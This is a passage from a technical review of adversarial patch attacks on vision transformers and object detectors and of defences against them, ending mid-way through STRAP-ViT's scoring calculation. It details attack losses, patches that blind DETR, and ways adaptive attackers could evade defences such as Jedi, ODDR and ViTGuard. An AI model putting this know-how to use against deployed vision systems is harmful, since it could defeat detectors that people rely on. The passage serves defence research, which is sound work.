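Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. Their dimensions are high, and the learned shift in layer normalisation leaves the inputs to attention uncentred. Lovisotto and colleagues measured weight scale by the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which is the most these matrices can stretch any input. In the first layer, this value was 61 for trained ViT-B and 175 for trained DeiT-B, compared with 0.8 before training.

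They describe the conditions as necessary, but the simulation shows only that each one makes capture easier. The singular values don't predict which model is more vulnerable. DeiT-B had larger ones than ViT-B in all six layers they list, yet it resisted their attacks much better. A large singular value helps the attacker only if the patch can push its key in the direction the matrices stretch.

### The Attention-Fool loss

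Attention-Fool adds a term to the classification loss that rewards high attention logits directly. Let $i^*$ be the patch's token and $B^{hl}_{ji^*}$ the logit between query $j$ and the patch's key in head $h$ of layer $l$. For one head, the loss is the average over all $n$ queries:

$$L^{hl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} B^{hl}_{ji^*}.$$

The attack combines the heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum:

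$$L_{kq} = \log \sum_{l}\sum_{h} e^{L^{hl}}.$$

The smooth maximum lets the optimiser focus on the heads that are easiest to attack without limiting it to one. On ViT-B, robust accuracy was 0.1% with the smooth maximum and 45.5% with a hard maximum, which counts only the head where the attack works best. A plain average worked as well as the smooth maximum, so the important thing is to attack many heads at once.

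The class-token version replaces the average over queries with the logit of the class token's query alone:

$$L^{hl}_{\star} = B^{hl}_{j^*i^*},$$

where $j^*$ is the class token. In the general loss the class token is one query among 197, so it has little say in the average, although the answer depends on it.

Computing the loss on attention logits rather than weights avoids the flat parts of the softmax. The slope of the attention weight $a$ with respect to its own logit is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.005 when the token has about 0.5% of the attention (as at the start), 0.25 when it has half, and 0.01 when it has 99%. A loss on the weight therefore gives the optimiser almost no signal from an ignored token, which is the one it needs to promote. The signal from a loss on the logit doesn't depend on $a$.

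A later experiment in *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) supports this choice, though it used faint perturbations of whole images instead of patches to scramble an object detector's attention. With the same target pattern, attacking the logits cut the detection score from 42.1 to 0.97, while attacking the attention weights cut it only to 7.96.

Attention-Fool rescales the queries and keys in each head so that their average length is 1 before it computes the logits. Without this step, adding an attention loss makes the attack much weaker. Robust accuracy on ViT-B was 13.5% under the plain classification loss, but about 80% when Lovisotto and colleagues added either attention loss without rescaling, close to the clean accuracy of 85.0%. They suggest that the losses of different heads were no longer comparable, so a few heads with large logits could dominate the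 objective whether or not they mattered to the class.

### Results on classifiers

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images and an untargeted patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner. The patch covered 0.5% of a 224-pixel image and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. Each attack ran for 250 steps. Lovisotto and colleagues also repeated each attack with momentum, which bases each step on a running average of past gradients and often finds better solutions. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under each attack, in per cent.

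| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy | With class-token loss | Cross-entropy, momentum | With class-token loss, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

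On ViT-B, the class-token loss cut robust accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. Momentum alone, with no attention term, cut it to 3.1%, so a better optimiser could have achieved much of the attention loss's effect on this model. Using both cut it to 0.1%. The benefit of adding the class-token loss to momentum was clearest on the 384-pixel ViT-B, where it cut robust accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%.

The class-token loss added little to the attack on DeiT-B, lowering robust accuracy by 2.3 points without momentum and 3.7 points with it. Momentum alone lowered it by 19 points. The general loss, which treats all queries alike, weakened the momentum attack on DeiT-B and left robust accuracy at 19.3%. On the 384-pixel version, the class-token loss changed the outcome for a net 11 images out of 1,000. ViT and DeiT share the same basic design, so how much an attention loss helps the attack must depend heavily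 on how the model was trained.

The class-token loss did not reliably help in targeted attacks either. With momentum, the success rate on ViT-B was 42.7% using cross-entropy alone and 43.6% with the class-token loss added. Without momentum, adding it reduced the success rate from 30.0% to 19.5%. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two losses needed a different balance, and they tried only one target class. It may also be that drawing attention away from the rest of the image is enough to make the model wrong, but producing a particular wrong answer also requires the right content in the patch's value vector.

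The comparison with ResNet50 depends on where the patch is placed. ResNet50 is most vulnerable to patches in the centre of the image, so placing them in the corner favours it. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch from the corner to the centre, robust accuracy under the momentum attack fell from 49.0% to 31.1% on ResNet50 but hardly changed on ViT-B. DeiT-B remained less robust than ResNet50, at 11.7% under the class-token loss. The 384-pixel DeiT-B was more robust than ResNet50, with 42.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, although the patch covered only a third as much of its image. The claim that every transformer tested was less robust than ResNet50 therefore holds only for patches in the corner.

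The attack also weakens as the patch shrinks below the size of a token. With momentum and the class-token loss, shrinking the patch to 12 by 12 pixels raised robust accuracy on DeiT-B from 13.1% to 39.2%, and an 8 by 8 patch raised it to 65.3%. On ViT-B, the 8 by 8 patch still cut accuracy from 85.0% to 50.1%, though it changed only a quarter of one image square.

### Patch-Fool

Patch-Fool begins by choosing the location. It runs the clean image through the model and adds up the attention that each token receives from all queries and heads in one layer:

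$$s_j = \sum_{h,i} a_j^{(h,i)}.$$

Here $a_j^{(h,i)}$ is the weight that query $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$. The patch goes on the image square with the highest total. Fu and colleagues take the total from the fifth layer by default, because tokens in later layers have mixed with one another and no longer correspond closely to their own squares.

The attack then changes the pixels in that square to increase the classification loss together with the attention that the patch's token $p$ receives:

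$$J = J_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l,h,i} a_p^{(l,h,i)},$$

with $\alpha = 0.002$ and the sum running over all layers, heads and queries. Unlike Attention-Fool, this formula uses the weights after the softmax. Another step deals with conflicts between the two goals. Whenever the attention gradient points against the classification gradient, the attack removes the opposing part from the attention gradient.

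Fu and colleagues tested each component on 2,500 ImageNet images. The patch's location made only a small difference on DeiT-B. Using the classification loss alone, they reduced its robust accuracy to 24.8% with a randomly placed patch and to 22.1% with one placed by attention. On ResNet-50, choosing the square by its gradients instead of at random lowered robust accuracy from 31.6% to 24.0%. This agrees with the earlier evidence that location matters less on a transformer.

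Their test of the attention loss on DeiT-B is more revealing:

| Objective | Robust accuracy, 1 square | Robust accuracy, 2 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 22.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention loss simply added | 63.5% | 16.1% |
| Attention loss with conflicts removed | 19.0% | 1.0% |

The attention loss improved the attack by about three points when it was combined properly, but made it much weaker when it was simply added. Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to poor convergence. This means that the changes that draw more attention to the patch are often not the ones that cause the model to make errors.

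Lovisotto and colleagues also ran the Patch-Fool loss in their own set-up, with a fixed corner location and PGD with momentum. It left DeiT-B with 52.9% accuracy, compared with 16.8% when they used no attention loss, and it did worse than plain cross-entropy on every other model too. They take this as confirmation that the softmax limits losses on attention weights. That may be part of it, but the flat softmax can explain only why such a loss fails to help, not why it weakens the attack. The DeiT-B result looks more like the 63.5% that Fu and colleagues got from simple addition than their 19.0%, so the conflict between the two gradients is a more likely cause. The weighting that suited Fu's optimiser may not have suited PGD.

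Fu and colleagues also varied how much of the square the attacker could change. With about 25 altered pixels in one square, DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50, at 69.0% against 57.0%. With about 200 of the 256 pixels altered, the order reversed, to 16.6% against 26.5%. The order also reversed when they let the attacker change every pixel in the square and raised the limit on the size of each change. At a limit of 8 levels out of 255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% and ResNet-50 51.2%, while at 128 levels they kept 14.5% and 24.6%. These results support what Joshi and colleagues inferred about changes inside a token, and they fit the simulation of capture, in which the attacker has to move one token a long way before most queries respond.

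Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, gave only partial protection. Fu and colleagues trained DeiT-Tiny on faint whole-image perturbations of up to 4 levels. Its robust accuracy against a one-square Patch-Fool attack rose from 4.0% to 22.5%, but its clean accuracy fell from 72.0% to 66.4%. With two squares attacked, the trained model's robust accuracy was only 6.3%.

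### A detector that one token can blind

The strongest evidence for attention capture comes from object detection. DETR (Detection Transformer) finds objects and draws boxes around them. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of features, and each cell of the grid becomes a token for a transformer. DETR has no class token, so Lovisotto and colleagues used the general loss, which they applied only to the first attention layer. The attack aimed to make DETR report objects as background.

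The patches were placed near the top left corner of 100 images, and any detected box that lay mostly inside the patch was ignored. A drop in mean average precision (mAP) therefore reflects objects missed elsewhere in the picture. mAP runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finds more objects and places their boxes more accurately. The table gives results for 64 by 64 pixel patches, which covered less than 0.64% of the image. R50 and R101 are the two sizes of convolutional network, and the dilated versions use a finer grid.

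| Patch objective | R50 | R50, dilated | R101 | R101, dilated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| Classification loss only | 34.9 | 17.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Attention loss only | 29.5 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Both losses | 21.0 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Classification loss only, one token restored | 39.0 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 35.7 |
| Attention loss only, one token restored | 52.1 | 53.5 | 50.7 | 57.1 |

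On R101, a patch optimised only to attract attention destroyed nearly all detections. The dilated models have at least 2,500 tokens, so if all logits start equal, one key's logit would have to rise by about 7.8 to take half of a query's attention, compared with 5.3 in ViT-B/16. This finer grid did not prevent patches from capturing attention. But the attention loss alone was less reliable for smaller patches. At 48 by 48 pixels, it did no better than the classification loss on R50 and did worse on R50's dilated version.

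The last two rows come from a control experiment in which Lovisotto and colleagues replaced only the targeted token with the corresponding token from the unpatched image. Detection recovered almost completely from the attention patches but hardly at all from the ordinary ones. The attention patches therefore worked through one token, while the ordinary patches worked through several of the tokens that the convolutional network had mixed them into.

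The control doesn't show that attention alone was responsible. The replaced token supplies both a key and a value, and restoring it undoes both.

Many newer detectors don't share this weakness because they use deformable attention, in which each query reads only a few sampled locations, so no single key is available to all queries. Jayasundara and colleagues describe a more recent attack that gets around this with two patches, one of which redirects the sampling points of nearby tokens to the other patch.

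### Does a patch work by hijacking attention?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who tested neither Attention-Fool nor Patch-Fool, say that a patch inflates attention towards its own token and thereby steers the class token. The DETR results show that this can happen, but the evidence from classifiers is more mixed.

A patch can also succeed against models without attention. In the one-square test by Joshi and colleagues, MLP-Mixer kept only 26.9% robust accuracy, less than ten points more than DeiT, and ResNet-50 was even closer to DeiT. In all of these models, the content of the patch travels through the network to the output, and in a transformer it does so through the value vectors.

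Attracting attention isn't enough either. When Lovisotto's group left out the rescaling and when Fu's group simply added the losses, the objective favoured attention more strongly and the patches became far less harmful. Neither group reports how much attention those patches drew, so poor optimisation could partly explain the failures. Even so, the results show that optimising for attention is different from optimising for errors. Lovisotto's group also found patches that caused errors on DeiT-B while changing attention in the last layer only slightly, though these patches may have drawn attention in earlier layers.

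Corrupting attention can also do damage without any token capturing it. Jayasundara and colleagues tried four ways of corrupting DETR's attention. The most harmful one spread attention evenly over the whole image, the opposite of capture, and cut the score from 42.1 to 0.97. Random noise of the same strength left the score at 39.9. Their perturbations changed the values as well as the attention, so the result doesn't separate the two effects, but it suggests that capture is one of several forms of disruption.

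The gains from an explicit attention loss don't measure how much attention capture contributes to an attack's success. Adding the class-token loss to a good ordinary attack on DeiT-B lowered robust accuracy from 16.8% to 13.1%, but the ordinary attack may already have captured a lot of attention. Neither group tried to separate the effect of attention from that of the values, which could be done by running the attacked image through the model with the attention weights taken from the clean image. Any errors that disappeared would have needed the change in attention, and the rest would come from the values alone.

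The head's output is the attention weight multiplied by the value, so the value probably carries the harmful content and the captured attention amplifies it. How much amplification a patch needs appears to vary between models, which is a problem for a defence that looks for tokens receiving too much attention. An ordinary momentum attack left ViT-B with 3.1% robust accuracy, although its objective did not reward attracting attention. An attacker who knew about such a defence could also penalise attention to the patch in the objective. Neither paper measures how little attention a patch needs to succeed.

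## Earlier defences that locate a patch and neutralise it

A defence that removes a patch needs a signal that distinguishes the patch from the rest of the image, a rule for when that signal is strong enough to act on, and a repair that stops the suspicious region from affecting the predicted class. Before STRAP-ViT, some defenders looked for the signal in the pixels, which works for any kind of network, while others looked at how the transformer processed the image. Most of the scores below come from models and attacks that are several years old, so they shouldn't be used to rank current defences.

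### Jedi: patches as regions of high entropy

Optimised patches tend to look like noise. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, measured this with Shannon entropy, which for a window of pixels is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in the window that have value $i$. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0. If all 256 possible values are equally common, the entropy is 8 bits.

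They compared 50 by 50 pixel crops from ordinary photographs with pieces of patches of the same size, and found that the patches had at least 30% higher entropy on average. They also tracked the entropy of one patch while they optimised it. The patch began as a uniform image, but its entropy soon passed the average for photographs and ended close to that of random noise. However, photographs of forests or busy streets also have high entropy, so the distributions for patches and photographs overlap.

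Jedi slides a window across the image and marks the places where the local entropy exceeds

$$t = \mu + (w_{\text{tol}} + w_{\text{img}})\,\sigma.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images, $w_{\text{tol}}$ sets how cautious the defence is, and $w_{\text{img}}$ adjusts the threshold to each image. Tarchoun and colleagues made the threshold adjustable because a fixed value that suited one scene did not suit another.

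The marked areas rarely match the outline of a patch. Jedi discards scattered areas, which mostly come from natural edges, and uses a small autoencoder, a type of neural network, to complete the remaining partial outlines into full patch shapes. It then inpaints each outlined region from the edge inwards, using weighted averages of nearby pixels.

On ImageNet, Brown's patch reduced a ResNet50's accuracy from 74.1% to 39.3%, and the Jedi defence brought it back to 64.3%, partly by locating patches accurately. Jedi found 87.2% of LaVAN patches, counting a patch as found if its overlap with the predicted outline was more than half of their combined area. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), an earlier defence that looks for abrupt changes between pixels, found 44.5%.

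One of the two adaptive tests that Tarchoun and colleagues describe used naturalistic patches, which a generative network makes to resemble real objects. These fooled image classifiers at most 8% of the time, so the test covered only person detectors, where Jedi restored up to 76% of the lost detections. But the patches were designed to look inconspicuous to people, without taking Jedi into account, so the attack isn't adaptive in the usual sense. On INRIA, a set of outdoor photographs, Jedi located only 38.8% of the naturalistic patches, while LGS located 73.1%.

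The other test targeted the defence. Entropy depends on counts of pixel values, so it has no useful gradient. Tarchoun and colleagues therefore optimised a patch in the ordinary way and stopped at intervals to check its entropy. If it was over the limit, they merged one colour at a time into the most similar colour, each time keeping the version that fooled the model most often, until the patch met the limit. With limits of 7 and 5 bits, the patches partly escaped detection, but their success rate dropped from 64% to as little as 8%. They suggest that a patch may inherently need high entropy because it must fit a lot of information into a small area, but acknowledge that this still needs a theoretical argument.

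The experiment only weakly supports that idea, because the gradient steps did not account for the limit on colours, and merging colours afterwards reversed some of the improvement. An optimiser limited to a small palette from the start might find better patches.

Entropy also depends only on how often each pixel value occurs, not on where the pixels are. A digital patch in pure black and white therefore has at most 1 bit of entropy, however intricate its pattern. Eykholt and colleagues fooled a model by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign, so an effective attack doesn't always need many colours, although their stickers had to work on only one object, which is easier than working on any image.

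### Simplifying the whole image

Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023), in *DefensiveDR*, dispensed with locating the patch and simplified the entire image. (Chattopadhyay is also the first author of STRAP-ViT.) The main version of the method uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes each colour channel $M$ of the image as a sum of simple patterns:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r \ge 0.$$

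Each term combines one vertical profile $u_i$ with one horizontal profile $v_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The strong terms contain broad structure, while the weak ones contain mostly fine detail. The defence keeps the $k$ strongest terms and drops the rest, on the assumption that the dropped terms contain most of the adversarial content.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues decided how much to keep by testing settings from 90% to 99% on an equal mix of clean and patched images. They chose the setting with the highest accuracy on patched images among those that lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 2%. They also tested a version that used t-SNE, a method normally used to plot high-dimensional data, and it scored about the same. They don't explain how they turned its output into an image that a classifier can process.

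The defence worked much better on small patches. Against Brown's patch at 38 by 38 pixels (2.9% of a 224-pixel image), it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 38.8% to 66.2%. At 50 by 50 pixels (5.0%), accuracy rose only from 4.5% to 24.5%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as agnostic to patch size. They also changed the setting with patch size, from 95% at 38 pixels to 99% at 41 and 90% at 44, and a real defender wouldn't know the size in advance.

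They state that knowing about the defence will not help an attacker, but give no experiment to support this. There is reason to doubt it, because SVD keeps strong patterns and a patch can be both strong and simple. If a 50×50-pixel patch is the product of one vertical and one horizontal profile, with pixel values from 0 to 1, its singular value can be as high as 50. For comparison, a 224×224-pixel channel of uniform mid-grey has a singular value of 112, so such a patch would rank among the strongest patterns in most photographs and would largely survive. Experiments would be needed to show whether a pattern this restricted could still fool the model.

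### ODDR: segments that don't fit the image

The same group then simplified only the suspicious part of the image. *ODDR* (Outlier Detection and Dimension Reduction; Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) cuts the image into overlapping fragments of 20 by 20 pixels, with a new fragment starting every 10 pixels. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 441 fragments, and each becomes a list of 1,200 numbers.

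An isolation forest then scores how unusual each fragment is. It consists of many random decision trees. Each tree picks one of the 1,200 numbers and a random threshold, splits the fragments into those above and below it, and repeats this on each group. A fragment that differs from the others tends to end up alone after only a few splits. If a fragment needs $h$ splits on average, its score is

$$s = 2^{-h/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H_{n-1} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

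where $c(n)$ is the average depth expected for $n$ fragments and $H_{n-1}$ is the harmonic number $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}$. For 441 fragments, $c(n)$ is about 11.3. A fragment at that depth scores 0.5, and one that is alone after four splits scores 0.78.

ODDR flags fragments by rank, so in the reported experiments it flags the 15% to 20% with the highest scores in every image, including images without a patch. It changes the image only where at least 20 to 30 flagged fragments overlap in a cluster. It then centres a square window on the most unusual fragment there and applies SVD inside the window, keeping 70% to 85% of the information.

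ViT-B/16 had a clean accuracy of 85.8%. The LaVAN patch reduced this to 9.2%, and ODDR restored it to 82.9%. ODDR also raised accuracy from 36.7% to 83.1% under Brown's patch and from 68.4% to 82.6% under GDPA. Unlike DefensiveDR, ODDR did not lose accuracy sharply as patches grew. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 under Brown's patch.

| Side of patch (pixels) | No defence | DefensiveDR | ODDR |
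|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38.8 | 66.2 | 75.6 |
| 41 | 21.1 | 53.3 | 77.1 |
| 44 | 14.2 | 46.6 | 76.4 |
| 47 | 9.0 | 36.5 | 77.2 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 77.8 |

The last figure, for a patch covering 5% of the picture, is suspiciously good because it is slightly higher than the 77.3% that ResNet-50 with ODDR scored on clean images. The difference is only about five of the 1,000 test images, so it may be chance. It may also come from tuning, since Chattopadhyay and colleagues report results at the best settings they found.

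The comparison with Jedi also overstates ODDR's advantage. In the abstract of the conference version, Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) compare 79.1% for ODDR with 64.34% for Jedi. The Jedi figure is identical to the one Tarchoun and colleagues published for a ResNet-50 with 74.1% clean accuracy, while the ODDR figure is for the larger ResNet-152, which had 81.2% clean accuracy. On ResNet-50, ODDR scored 75.6%, a smaller lead over Jedi.

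Small patches may escape the cluster rule. A 38-pixel patch touches 25 to 36 of ODDR's fragments, enough to form a cluster. A 16-pixel patch touches only 9 to 16, so with the reported settings it could trigger the repair only if ODDR also flagged neighbouring fragments outside the patch. Yet Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small on most images with patches of that size. A defender could lower the minimum cluster size, but then more clusters in clean images would qualify for repair.

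Chattopadhyay and colleagues could not differentiate through an isolation forest, so their adaptive attack made the patch statistically similar to the rest of the image. They averaged the means and standard deviations of randomly chosen clean fragments, then optimised the patch while keeping its mean within 0.5 of the average mean and its standard deviation between one and two times the average standard deviation. They don't give the pixel scale. A tolerance of 0.5 allows almost any average brightness if pixels run from 0 to 1, but fixes it almost exactly if they run from 0 to 255.

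The constraint did hide the patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured how far each fragment lay from the overall distribution of the image, and fragments on an ordinary patch formed a separate peak. With the constrained patch, the separate peak disappeared, leaving a single distribution with a long tail. But the constrained patch also did little damage, reducing the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 only from 78% to 73%. ODDR brought it back to 76%.

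They conclude that a patch has to be unusual to work. But ODDR's 76% accuracy under their adaptive attack is higher than the 70.2% it achieved on the same model against an ordinary 38-pixel LaVAN patch. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse LaVAN, so a competent adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. Theirs did less because it forced the patch to resemble an average fragment, when evasion only requires keeping enough fragments out of the most unusual fifth.

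### Attention that rises in a few layers

A pixel detector relies on a patch's appearance, which is only indirectly related to whether the patch fools the model. In *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied what patches do inside the model, using attention-based attacks that cover 1% to 3% of the image and can reduce accuracy to 0%. They found that a patch is active in only a few layers and "lazy" in the others, where it has little effect on attention.

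The transformer's residual connections plausibly explain how brief activity can corrupt the whole model. They preserve harmful content that reaches other tokens in one layer, so the patch does not need to attract attention again. This would also fit the DeiT-B patches that Lovisotto and colleagues found, which barely changed attention in the last layer.

ARMRO's detection rule follows from the same observation. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) describes the defence as finding tokens with high attention scores during the active stage, typically in the middle layers, and then masking the corresponding squares of the input image.

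Choosing the right layers makes the signal stronger. Suppose a token receives 20% of the attention in three layers and 0.5% in the other nine. Its average over all 12 layers is 5.4%, which a token on an interesting object might also reach. Its average over just those three layers is 20%, about 40 times an equal share.

Liu and colleagues report that the defence correctly detects more than 95% of patches. That rate doesn't measure how often the defence masks innocent squares, or how often the model classifies the repaired image correctly. The attacks in the study also relied on attention, which made them the kind most likely to be caught this way. An attacker who knew the rule could add a penalty for attention in the middle layers. How much this would weaken the attack depends on how much attention a patch needs, which the experiments with Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool did not settle.

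### ViTGuard: comparing the image with a reconstruction

ViTGuard checks whether the model's internal state changes when another network redraws part of the image, and it doesn't assume that a patch attracts unusual attention. The other network is a masked autoencoder, a transformer that hides some image squares and predicts them from the rest. Sun and colleagues trained it on clean images only, so it should replace a hidden piece of a patch with something ordinary.

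ViTGuard runs both the original image $x$ and the reconstruction $r(x)$ through the classifier. From a chosen layer, it takes the attention map and the class token, and computes for each

$$D(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(r(x)) \rVert_2,$$

where $f$ is the attention map or the class token. On a clean image, the two versions should give similar results. If either distance exceeds its threshold, that detector classes the image as adversarial. Sun and colleagues set the thresholds so that each detector wrongly flags 1% or 5% of clean images.

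This works only if the reconstruction removes the patch. If a patch occupies one image square and the autoencoder hides half of the squares at random, the patch stays in place half of the time. Several rounds with different masks would solve this but require more computation.

Sun and colleagues tested ViTGuard on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, three datasets of small images, against nine attacks that included Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool. The better of the two detectors had an AUC at or near 1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 means perfect separation. In their main threat model, the attacker optimised the image without taking the detector into account. They also developed an adaptive attack to evade the detectors and report that ViTGuard withstood it.

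The classifier and the autoencoder are both differentiable, so an attacker can include the detector in the objective:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[L(x_p) - \lambda_A D_A(x_p) - \lambda_C D_C(x_p)\big].$$

Here $x_p$ is the image with the patch, $L$ is the classification loss, and $D_A$ and $D_C$ are the distances for the attention map and the class token. The average over random masks $m$ is expectation over transformation, with masking as the transformation.

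Evasion under this objective is harder than matching a pixel statistic. When the autoencoder hides the patch, the reconstruction is close to the clean image. The patched image must then closely resemble the clean image at the layer ViTGuard inspects and still be misclassified, so most of the patch's effect has to appear in later layers. Sun and colleagues found that the deepest layers, which detectors for convolutional networks often use, are not necessarily the best choice for transformers, but inspecting an earlier layer leaves more layers afterwards in which the patch can take effect.

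### Limiting a token's influence without finding the patch

Mu and Wagner's robust self-attention (2021) limits how much any single token can affect the result, so the defence doesn't need to find the patch first. Ordinary self-attention uses a weighted average, which an attacker can shift without limit by changing the value of the patch's token.

A median illustrates the general principle. If 196 tokens have the value 1 and one has the value 1,000, their mean is about 6 but their median is still 1. But the protection must hold even when the patch captures attention, and a median weighted by attention would fail once the patch held more than half the weight.

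Smoothed attention, the temperature method that Gu and colleagues tried, also acts on every token, but it reduces only the attention weight. A limit on a token's total contribution would also account for its value vector, which matters because some patches cause errors without drawing much attention. To evade this limit, an attacker would have to keep each token's contribution within the accepted range and build up the error over several heads and layers.

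### What an attacker must imitate, and what the repair costs

| Defence | What the patch has to do to escape | What the defence does to suspicious content |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Keep local entropy below the threshold for the scene | Fills it in from nearby pixels |
| DefensiveDR | Survive simplification | Simplifies the whole image |
| ODDR | Keep its fragments out of the top ranks, or touch too few to form a cluster | Simplifies a window around it |
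| Liu and colleagues | Attract ordinary attention in the active layers | Masks the image squares |
| ViTGuard | Leave the attention map and class token close to those of the reconstruction | Flags the whole image |
| Robust self-attention | Keep each token's contribution within the accepted range | Limits its contribution |

Pixel statistics are the easiest signals to imitate because an attacker can change them without involving the model. Tests of Jedi and ODDR suggest that imitating them weakens the patch, but the attacker in both cases used a rough constraint instead of optimising against the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, an independent comparison published in 2025, found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. Signals inside the transformer are closer to the cause of the error, which gives the attacker less freedom, though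 each still measures only part of what the patch does. The same applies to STRAP-ViT, which scores tokens by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

Each repair also lowers accuracy on images without a patch. DefensiveDR alters every image, and accuracy falls further as it removes more information. Under the SVD settings used in the tests with Brown's patch, the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 78.4% to 77.1% when the defence kept 99% of the information, to 76.2% at 95% and to 74.4% at 90%.

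ODDR's more selective repair lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 points on three convolutional networks. Simplifying the window also did less damage than filling it with a single value, by up to 15% on ImageNet, because a window in the wrong place still kept most of its content. Inpainting keeps nothing from the region it replaces. Tarchoun and colleagues report that 2.8% of the predictions that had stayed correct despite the patch became wrong after Jedi's repair. This figure is for patched images, so it can't be compared directly with a loss of clean accuracy.

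Masking a few squares probably reduces a transformer's accuracy only slightly, since DeiT-small tolerated severe ordinary corruption of 32 squares in the experiment by Gu and colleagues. Accuracy would drop more if the mask covered the main object, where the model's attention also tends to concentrate in a clean image.

ViTGuard leaves accepted images unchanged but rejects some clean ones. If it rejects an image whenever either of its two detectors flags it, and each has a 5% false positive rate, it rejects between 5% and 10% of clean images, depending on how often the detectors wrongly flag the same images. A person could check the rejected images in a photo archive, but a car approaching a junction still needs a prediction.

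## STRAP-ViT: how it selects and transforms tokens

Chattopadhyay and colleagues released STRAP-ViT in March 2026, and the Design Automation Conference (DAC) accepted it for its 2026 meeting. Like ODDR, it looks for parts of an image that don't fit and weakens only those, but it works on tokens instead of pixels. It acts between the linear embedding, which produces the tokens, and the first block.

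In the detection phase, the defence scores every token and selects the most abnormal ones. In the mitigation phase, it applies a random sequence of transformations to each selected token, and the model then runs as usual. The model needs no retraining, but the defender needs clean images to establish what normal tokens look like.

### Scoring a token

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares probability distributions, and a token is a list of 768 numbers, some of them negative. STRAP-ViT therefore applies a softmax to each token:

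$$p_{t,c} = \frac{e^{z_{t,c}}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_{t,k}}},$$

where $z_{t,c}$ is the number in channel $c$ of the token at position $t$. Attention uses the same function across tokens, but here it runs across the channels of a single token. The result is 768 positive numbers that sum to 1. They aren't the probabilities of any event, and the softmax serves only to put the token into a form that the divergence can handle.

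The defence compares $p_t$ with $q_t$, a reference distribution for the same position computed from clean images. A separate reference for each position makes sense because the model adds a position vector to every token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that these vectors are more similar for squares that are close together or in the same row or column. With one reference for the whole image, a token could look abnormal just because of where it is.

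The comparison builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{m_c},$$

which *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) describes informally as the information lost when $m$ stands in for $p$. This quantity changes if $p$ and $m$ swap places, and it is infinite if $m$ gives zero probability to something that $p$ allows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

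$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

*Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) gives an equivalent form in terms of the entropy $H$, which is also the form STRAP-ViT computes:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H(m) - \tfrac12\big(H(p)+H(q)\big).$$

The two forms are equal because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. The terms in $\ln p$ and $\ln q$ give the two negative entropies, and the terms in $\ln m$ combine into the entropy of the average. A mixture of two different distributions has higher entropy than the two have on average, and the JSD is the difference. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.693.

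The token's score is the square root,

$$s_t = \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}(p_t, q_t)},$$

which can be at most about 0.83. Unlike the JSD itself, the square root is a true distance, so two tokens that each lie within 0.1 of the same reference can't be more than 0.2 apart. This property does little for detection, though. Taking a square root never changes which of two tokens scores higher, so it doesn't affect a ranking, and it only rescales a threshold set at a given percentile of clean scores.

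A token with three channels is enough to show the calculation. The token $(2.08, 0, 0)$ becomes $p = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ after the softmax. Suppose the reference at its position is $q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$. The average is $m = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, and

$$D(p\,\|\,m) = 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.6} + 2 \times 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.092,$$

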